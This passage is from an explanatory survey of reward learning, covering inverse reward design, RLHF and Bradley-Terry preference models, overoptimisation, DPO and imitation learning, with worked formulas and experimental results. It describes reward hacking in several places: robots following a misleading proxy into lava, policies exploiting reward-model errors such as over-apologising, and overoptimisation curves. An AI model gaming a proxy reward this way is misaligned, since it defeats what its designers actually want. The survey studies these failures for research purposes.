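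A second version tested reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that agreed throughout training, but on the test maps one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. A robot that took the written reward literally and relied on the first sensor would head for the lava. The IRD robot had no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so it preferred targets that both sensors identified.

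In both versions the IRD robot entered lava less often than the literal one. The paper plots these results as a bar chart and doesn't give the percentages.

The harder version removed the terrain labels. Each square produced 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain, and nothing marked lava as a separate category. The intended rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The experimenters turned these into a proxy in two ways:

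- They fitted a linear function to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains, so that it predicted reward directly from the raw numbers. The results were close to those of the simpler versions, and the IRD robot avoided lava although the designer had neither penalised it nor built a detector for it.
- They trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attached the rewards to the labels. All the methods did much worse, because the classifier had to give lava one of the three familiar labels and was quite likely to call at least one lava square a target.

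The second result matters more for practical use because many systems process their observations before they compute a reward. If this step makes something new look familiar, the assistant may have no uncertainty left and so no reason to be cautious.

No human designer took part in any of these experiments. In the simpler versions, the experimenters chose the proxy at random. The results show that the inference and the planning work together on small maps, but not that people write rewards the way the formula assumes. One peer reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked for a realistic task with a reward from a real person. Another asked how to choose the prior, which matters a great deal because it is all the robot can rely on when it meets lava.

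### What the designer has to get right

IRD protects against the designer leaving something out of the reward because it was absent from training, but much less against mistakes about things that were present. Suppose Alice's training maps include a flower bed, and she forgets to penalise driving over it. The robot drives over it in training and she doesn't notice. An IRD assistant will treat her reward as evidence that she doesn't mind, since a competent designer who cared about the flowers would have written a different one.

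The formula allows only for a simple kind of mistake, in which worse proxies are less likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out systematic errors, such as those of a designer who always underestimates how bad a particular outcome is.

The method also assumes that the designer can write a workable reward. Carroll doubts this for complex environments and gives the example of running an economy, where a designer without a simulator may find it hard to write a reward that works in even one test case.

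*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment, which is easier than finding one that works in all of them. The assistant combines the proxies by assuming that each is independent evidence about the same true reward. If the designer copies her last proxy and adjusts a few numbers, this assumption fails and the assistant will be more confident than it should be.

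The people who build the assistant must also tell it which environments the designer had in mind. If it wrongly assumes she tested on lava, it will treat the missing penalty as a sign that lava is fine. They must also include a candidate reward close to the true one. If the robot represented terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, for example, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wants.

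### The price of caution

A robot that avoids whatever it can't evaluate will avoid good things as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. If gold was absent from training, the robot has no more evidence about it than about lava, so a robot that plans for the worst case will treat the two alike. They expected that asking the designer further questions would solve this.

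*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed a way to do this. In its example, Alice is setting up an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid an overnight flight. She starts by penalising price alone, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. When she adds a penalty for layovers, it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she thinks she has finished. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and the next time, the assistant buys one.

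Standard IRD infers only that the $7 flight was the best available, not how much Alice dislikes flying overnight. In the active version, she therefore chooses between two reward functions that ignore stops. One would lead the assistant to pick a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but when she chooses the second, the assistant learns that she would pay at least $2 more to fly by day.

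The assistant chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

$$\mathcal{H}[w \mid \text{question}, D] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\left[\mathcal{H}[w \mid \text{question}, r^*]\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, *w* is Alice's answer, *D* is the record of earlier questions and answers, and the average is over the assistant's current belief about the true reward $r^*$. The first term is high when the assistant can't predict her answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the assistant knew her true reward, which rules out questions she would answer almost at random.

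Asking a designer to compare poor reward functions can reveal much more than asking only for the best one. With five reward functions and a perfectly rational designer, the question of which is best has five possible answers, while enough pairwise questions can reveal the full ranking out of 120 possible rankings.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated flight shopping, with 100 flights and 20 features, and on a 10-by-10 grid. They measured regret in environments the assistant had not seen. The assistant learned more from large questions at first, but small questions, even chosen at random, led to lower regret than full IRD after as few as five rounds. Choosing the questions actively lowered regret further.

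These results depend on a simulated designer whose β the assistant knew exactly. Mindermann and colleagues also assumed that people answer a question with many options as reliably as one with few, which they call unrealistic. Their assistant planned with the average reward, so the experiments don't show how asking questions and planning cautiously work together.

The method also fails on the example that motivated IRD. All its questions concern behaviour in the training environment, so if that environment has no lava, the answers can't show how much the designer minds it. The same is true of the pot of gold. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing new training environments to fill such gaps, but a person or an algorithm would still have to identify lava as something to include.

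### Recent work on imperfect rewards

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 share IRD's premise that a system should not simply obey an imperfect reward, but they handle the problem differently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human feedback to correct a proxy. The method assumes the proxy is optimistic, but on a small safety gridworld it still beat other ways of repairing the reward when the proxy was not.

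*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites IRD and trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards, all sufficiently correlated with the true one. This resembles worst-case planning, but the set comes from an assumed level of correlation rather than from reasoning about why the designer wrote the reward she did. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to make a system learn less from rewards that are likely to be wrong, including rewards learned from human feedback.

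*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as unknown and the proxy as an approximation of it. It assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy provides no further information about the environment the system acts in. IRD adds a second environment, the one the designer tested in, and the assistant uses the difference between the two to infer which parts of the proxy to distrust.

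## What does learning from human feedback assume about the people who give it?

Learning from human feedback requires less of people than inverse reward design, which needs someone who can write a workable reward function. A person only has to look at two results and say which is better, and an algorithm infers a reward from many such answers.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate these answers. For each of about 33,000 other prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict the rankings. OpenAI then used reinforcement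 learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. To connect scores with choices, the method uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and Δ for the first answer's lead over the second. The probability that a person prefers the first answer is

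$$\sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

where σ is the logistic function. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, rearranged, with β set to 1. A lead of 1 point therefore again means 73%, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

Training adjusts the scores to minimise the loss

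$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. If the reward model gives the preferred answer a lead of 2, the loss is 0.13. If it gives the other answer that lead, the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes cost the most.

Setting β to 1 moves the labellers' reliability into the scale of the reward; it does not mean that everyone is equally reliable. If labellers choose one answer over another 73% of the time, that answer may be slightly better, or it may be much better and the labellers were in a hurry. The reward model learns a gap of 1 in both cases.

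The last step looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting away from the starting model, $\pi_{ref}$. The *KL divergence*, $D_{KL}$, measures how much the policy's probabilities for different answers have changed, and λ sets how strongly that change is penalized. (Most papers call this weight β, but it is unrelated to human rationality.) The penalty is there because people compared answers much like the starting model's, so the reward model's scores are less reliable for other answers.

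### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that a few hours of human time could be enough to teach an agent a task. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to answer. They could pick the clip they preferred, call the two equal or say that they couldn't compare them. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward.

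Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each. With human feedback, the system never beat the first level of *Qbert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the driving game *Enduro*, it beat the same kind of system trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. It also taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

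*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's descriptive writing to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising was less successful. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers liked these summaries very much, possibly because some labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

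*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) responded by training labellers more carefully and checking their answers throughout the project. The study collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Two years later, InstructGPT applied the method to general instructions. Labellers preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

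### How often people agree

Even Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four texts, compared with 25% by guessing. Later projects mostly used two options, where guessing gives 50%. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic chose crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and accepted lower agreement in return in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked people to judge helpfulness and safety separately. *HREF* (2024) collected four judgements of each pair of answers across 11 kinds of task.

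| Project | Who or what was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers with researchers | 77% |
| | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| | Labellers who did not | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, one overall judgement | 61.65% |
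| | Crowdworkers, helpfulness only | 69.00% |
| | Crowdworkers, safety only | 66.53% |
| *HREF* | Annotators, average over all tasks | 67.0% |

These figures show that people often disagree about which of two answers is better, even after training and with detailed instructions. The figures come from different tasks, so they aren't evidence that one team's labellers were better than another's.

Agreement rates don't show why people disagree, and the reason matters when learning from human feedback. Two labellers would agree 73% of the time if everyone had the same taste but each person picked the better answer only 84% of the time, choosing the other by mistake. They would also agree 73% of the time if nobody made mistakes, but 84% of people preferred one answer and 16% preferred the other. The Bradley-Terry model fits the same reward in both cases, although in the second there are two groups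 who want different things.

### What the method takes for granted

Fitting one reward to these answers makes sense if people can see what matters, judge it on one stable scale, make only random mistakes, and are similar enough to treat as a single person. CIRL shares some of these assumptions but gives the human a different role.

A labeller can reward only what she can see. Christiano and colleagues removed the usual penalty for too much force at the joints from the true reward in their robotics tasks, because a person watching a clip can't see force. With language models, the labeller is usually not the person who asked the question, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that she may not be able to tell from the prompt what the user meant. In CIRL, the human also has to see the state of the world, but she is working on her own task and knows what she wants from it.

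CIRL and learning from feedback both assume a fixed scale of value. That assumption may be close enough for one person making soup, but Ouyang and colleagues needed it to hold across a group of labellers whose instructions changed. When a request might cause harm, labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The *Safe RLHF* figures suggest the same difficulty, since people agreed more often when they didn't have to trade helpfulness against safety in a single answer. A single score also can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes.

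The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people's mistakes don't favour either of two equally valuable answers, and that mistakes become rarer as the gap in value grows. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of choices were random, because people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the choice is. The predicted probability of a choice therefore never rises above 95%. This accounts for slips, but not for habits such as favouring copied sentences, which bias every choice in the same direction.

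The model also treats each answer as a sincere report of which option is better. In CIRL, a person may choose an action for what it will teach the assistant, and a pragmatic assistant allows for this. A labeller might do the same, for instance by always rejecting long answers to discourage them. The reward model would treat each rejection as her judgment that the long answer was worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that people whose preferences differ can have an incentive to answer strategically.

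CIRL has one human, so it has nobody to pool. Learning from feedback has to combine many, and the loss function does so without anyone choosing a rule for it. Suppose a chatbot can answer a medical question directly, answer it with a warning, or refuse. Of the labellers, 60% rank the direct answer first, the warning second and refusal last. The other 40% rank the warning first, refusal second and the direct answer last. If people compare each pair equally often, the average share of comparisons each answer wins is as follows:

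- The direct answer wins 60% of the time against both alternatives, so it averages 60%.
- The answer with a warning wins 40% of the time against the direct answer and always beats refusal, so it averages 70%.
- Refusal wins 40% of the time against the direct answer and never beats the warning, so it averages 20%.

The reward model scores the answer with a warning highest, although most people prefer the direct one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a proof that Bradley-Terry training ranks options as an election method called the *Borda count* would. It also cites a result by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that the majority's choice wins if only one evaluator labels each comparison. The Borda count is a respectable election method, and a developer may want a compromise here, but few developers have chosen it knowingly.

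A CIRL assistant stays uncertain about the reward while it acts, and keeps learning from what the person does. In learning from feedback, by contrast, the policy trains on one score for each answer, which doesn't show how sure the reward model is. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors and used their disagreement to decide which clips to show people next, but the policy maximised only the average of their predictions.

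In CIRL theory, an assistant with nothing more to learn should maximise average reward, where the average covers every reward function the evidence allows. Averaging over a few fitted networks may not achieve this, because they may all make the same mistake. A chatbot trained this way may still ask a user what she meant, but only if its training happened to favour asking.

### What comparisons cannot determine

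Even unlimited comparisons from ideal labellers would leave some things about the reward unknown. The simplest example is its zero point, because comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

People who give feedback on language models compare answers to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to every score for one prompt doesn't affect those comparisons, so a score of 5 for a poem and 2 for a tax calculation doesn't show that the poem is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that these shifts don't change the best policy, because a policy only chooses among answers to a given prompt.

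Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the limits of what comparisons can reveal about a reward function in tasks with many steps. If people compare only complete runs from the start, the reward function could give a robot points for entering a room and subtract the same number later. Each run's total would stay the same, so no comparison could detect it. Comparing fragments of any length would reveal it, because some fragments end before the reward function subtracts the points.

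A labeller who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about their preferences than one who never does. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 95% of the time. Under the Boltzmann formula, A scores about 1 point higher than B, and B about 3 points higher than C. An assistant can then infer that they would rather have B for certain than a coin toss between A and C. If people never made mistakes, they would choose A over B and B over C every time. The assistant could then infer the order but not the size of the gaps, so it couldn't tell whether they would prefer B or the coin toss. This method only works if people's mistakes follow the formula. If they don't, the assistant will get the gaps wrong.

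Finally, comparisons can't reveal the reward of anything that cannot happen in training, so lava is a problem here, as it is for inverse reward design. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the related point that, for language models, reward scores can be meaningfully compared only between answers, or features of answers, that similar comparisons in the training data connect.

An assistant using inverse reward design would act cautiously where these gaps occur, whereas a reward model assigns whatever score its network produces.

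### Why more optimisation eventually makes things worse

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model, then asked people to judge the summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, people liked them less even as the reward model kept predicting improvement. With the weakest penalties, people judged the higher-scoring summaries to be worse. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

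Measuring overoptimization precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers and whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

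They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks its favourite. Write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score then followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where *a* and *b* are positive numbers that differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise, peak and then fall.

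For best-of-*n*, quality peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With the made-up values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the peak would be at *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. All the improvement would be gone at *d* = 4, or about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then successfully tested its predictions up to *n* = 60,000.

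Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but overoptimised by about the same amount. The KL penalty gave no better trade-off between quality and distance than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

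The gold model met almost all of the method's assumptions about labellers. Its scores defined quality, so they left out nothing that mattered. It used one stable scale, always picked the answer it scored higher, and was the only labeller. Quality still fell, so better labellers alone would not prevent overoptimisation. The reward model also has to generalise from a limited number of answers to all the others a policy might find.

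Random errors in the reward model do not explain the fall either. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an unrelated random error, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Optimising for high scores then selects some answers that are good and some whose errors happened to raise their scores. On average, half of any gain in score is a gain in true quality, so true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must cause the fall. A likely cause is that the errors are larger for answers unlike those in the training data, and strong optimisation tends to produce such answers.

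*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy can exploit this by apologising more, even when no apology is needed.

Fresh comparisons help because people can then give the new behaviour a low rating. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the system playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this kind of failure. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week with new feedback. This is the closest the method comes to CIRL's continuing exchange between human and assistant, but the system is corrected between rounds of training instead of during the task.

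It is less clear how much new data a developer needs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that overoptimisation has remained remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

### Preference training without a reward model

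*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. It starts from the objective above, reward minus the KL penalty. For any reward function, the best policy is known to be

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

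This policy raises or lowers the starting model's probability for each answer according to the reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, but calculating it is impractical because it sums over every possible answer.

Rafailov and colleagues turn the equation around to get the reward from the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the starting model:

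$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Suppose λ is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the answer people preferred and halved the probability of the other. The policy then implies that people would choose the preferred answer two thirds of the time. If they choose it more often than that, training pushes the two probabilities further apart.

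In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising text and responding in single-turn dialogue, and it was much simpler to run. But it makes the same assumptions about people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that DPO inherits the pooling problem, because it removes the separate reward model without specifying whose preferences count.

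Overoptimisation also remains a problem in DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), quality can start to decline before the end of the first pass through the training data.

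### AI feedback and automatic checks

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes human comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model as still the standard method in the research literature. But a language model can make the comparisons instead, as in *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). Rafailov and colleagues mention an early version in which people supplied only a written rubric for qualities such as harmlessness, and a model applied it.

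A standard reward model returns a number, but some AI judges are now *generative reward models*, which write their verdicts as text, often with reasons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) compares judges trained to give only an answer with judges trained to reason first, and uses their preferences to train policies with a version of DPO. It also draws on earlier work that distinguishes a judge's accuracy at predicting preferences from the quality of the policy it produces. An accurate judge may still make a few errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

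AI feedback is cheap, and it can match people about as well as they match each other. In the *HREF* tests, one method based on GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 67.4% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 67.0% of the time. But agreement with people can't show that the judge is right where they are wrong, and a judge that made the same mistakes as people would score well. People still have to write the rubric, which has some of the weaknesses of a written reward. It covers the cases its writers thought of, and the judge has to guess about the rest.

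Some tasks need no human judge, because a program can compute the reward by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or by running code against a set of tests. This removes every assumption about how people choose, but it only works for tasks where someone can write such a check, which excludes tasks like writing a condolence letter. The check is also a proxy reward, since code can pass all its tests and still not do what the user wanted.

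## What does imitation assume about the person imitated?

Imitation learning assumes that the demonstrator's actions would also be right for the assistant. It does not need a theory of why she acts as she does, and it has no proxy reward for a system to exploit.

### Copying one action at a time

Behavioural cloning starts from a list of pairs. Each pair consists of a state the expert was in and the action she took there, such as a camera image of the road and the angle of her steering wheel. An algorithm then fits a policy to these pairs, much as an image classifier learns to label photographs. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, write its aim as

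$$\pi_{BC} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the list of pairs. The best policy is the one that gives the expert's actions the highest probability.

A driver's steering determines what she sees next, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. The lecture notes *Imitation Learning* describe a car that learns from an expert who always stays in the centre of her lane. If the car drifts slightly to the left, it reaches a position that never occurred in its training data. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything the expert showed it.

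Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states the expert visits. If *J* is the total expected cost and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, then

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

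The bound grows with the square of *T* because there are *T* chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to *T* steps. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, mistakes that had no further effect would spoil one step on average. The bound allows all 100 steps to go wrong.

Real tasks may be kinder than this worst case, but the growth can still be steep. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006), in which a system predicts a sequence and uses each prediction to make the next. The expected number of mistakes is

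$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

At a 1% error rate, this gives about half a mistake over 10 steps and about 29 over 100 steps. The same formula describes a system in which one wrong prediction makes every later one wrong until a second mistake cancels the first.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues call their solution *DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then does the task itself, and the expert records what she would have done in each state it reaches. The learner adds these choices to its data, trains again on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. The data soon include the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

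After enough rounds, one of the resulting policies satisfies

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve on the states visited during training, and *O*(1) is a constant that does not grow with *T*. The number *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If *u* is 2, a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds a cost of 2, plus the constant. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before. A 1% error rate is also harder to reach, because it now covers the states that follow mistakes.

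Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and each round added about one lap of data. With plain cloning, more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. Its expert always jumped from a distance, so the data had no examples of what to do next to one. The player trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck. DAgger made less difference on a handwriting task, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%, because only a small part of the input depended on the previous prediction.

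The drawback is that the expert must keep answering questions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that this is often unnecessary. They analyse cloning with the logarithmic objective given above instead of a count of mistakes. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and the learner uses one policy for every step, the lost reward grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Under these conditions, asking the expert more questions does not, in general, improve the result further. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the share of reward lost did not rise as the task got longer.

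Both results can be true, because Ross and colleagues take the error rate as given, while Foster and colleagues start from a given number of complete demonstrations. Foster and colleagues also assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. The Mario player almost certainly could not, because its expert was a planning program with access to the game's full internal state, while the player had only features of the screen. People who give demonstrations also often know things the learner does not.

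### When the person's action is wrong for the assistant

Cloning assumes that the assistant should do what the person did. Carroll points out that this assumption can fail because people act badly or inconsistently, or because the assistant differs from them.

Suppose a woman drives past a school every morning to drop off her son. If the school is not among the candidate goals, inverse reinforcement learning may infer that she likes long drives. A cloned policy avoids this error because it infers nothing about what she wants. But it will also drive past the school during the holidays, unless the demonstrations include some. If she tends to brake late, it will brake late too. The data do not show that the detour has a purpose and that the late braking is a bad habit.

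Copying also goes wrong when the assistant has different abilities or knowledge than the person it copies. If a tall cook reaches for the top shelf, a short robot that copies her won't reach it. A chemist who writes down a boiling point may have just looked it up. If a language model doesn't know the figure, learning to copy her answer also teaches it to state figures it doesn't know.

Even good teaching can mislead an imitator. An assistant that copied the simulated teacher in the CIRL grid experiment would repeat the teacher's route through the high-reward areas every time instead of planning a better one.

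### Language models as imitators

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar describe this as a Markov decision process without a reward function. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added.

In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of existing text, which amounts to behavioural cloning of everyone who wrote it. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) does the same with a smaller set of example answers, as in the first stage of InstructGPT. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SFT as training a model to imitate experts.

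Researchers disagree about how far the theory of compounding errors applies to language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) applies the quadratic bound to SFT and proposes learning a reward function from the demonstrations alongside the policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, are less sure that the usual argument for practice holds for them, because a language model normally can't delete a bad token the way a driver who drifts can steer back. Practising on its own mistakes may therefore teach a model little about recovering from them.

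Swamy and colleagues also ask why learning a reward first should help, since a reward model can't contain more information than the data it learned from. They prove that, under ideal conditions, this approach produces policies only as good as those trained directly on the data. Their best-supported explanation for why it works better in practice is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one, which makes a good reward easier to learn than a good policy. Their experiments used preferences between summaries, but they argue that similar reasoning applies to SFT.

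There is some evidence that plain copying leaves part of a demonstration unused. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a special case of an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, so a fine-tuned model already contains an implicit reward for each token. They extracted this reward and used it to train the model further by reinforcement learning. The resulting models consistently beat the original SFT models on instruction-following tests.

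### Does imitation generalise?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter model on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, it learned to give directions as compass points, but the test required "left" and "right". After some initial supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they trained the model further with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, in which a program checked its answers. The table shows the share of card problems solved and of navigation steps taken correctly under the new rules.

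| Test under new rules | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is striking because only the words for turning changed. Still, reinforcement learning needed the initial supervised fine-tuning to give the model a stable answer format.

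Later studies have reached mixed conclusions. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that reinforcement learning consistently beat SFT at translating legal texts. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that ordinary SFT can generalise as well as reinforcement learning, or better, if the training data are suitable. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) criticises Chu and colleagues for training relatively briefly, and many other studies for using small or early models.

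Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, show how much generalization depends on the training data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one correct solution per problem did about as well on maths, but worse on the other tasks.

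This comparison favoured reinforcement learning, which had generated eight solutions to each problem. When Hou and colleagues used the same number of solutions for SFT, about 138,000, it generalised about as well as reinforcement learning. About 98,000 of these solutions had wrong final answers, but including them helped, possibly because they contained correct steps.

The source of the solutions also mattered. With one solution per problem, SFT generalised better when the solutions came from a copy of the same model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning than when they came from a model twice the size. With the full number of solutions per problem, SFT on a mixture of 90% from the copy and 10% from the larger model produced better results than reinforcement learning.

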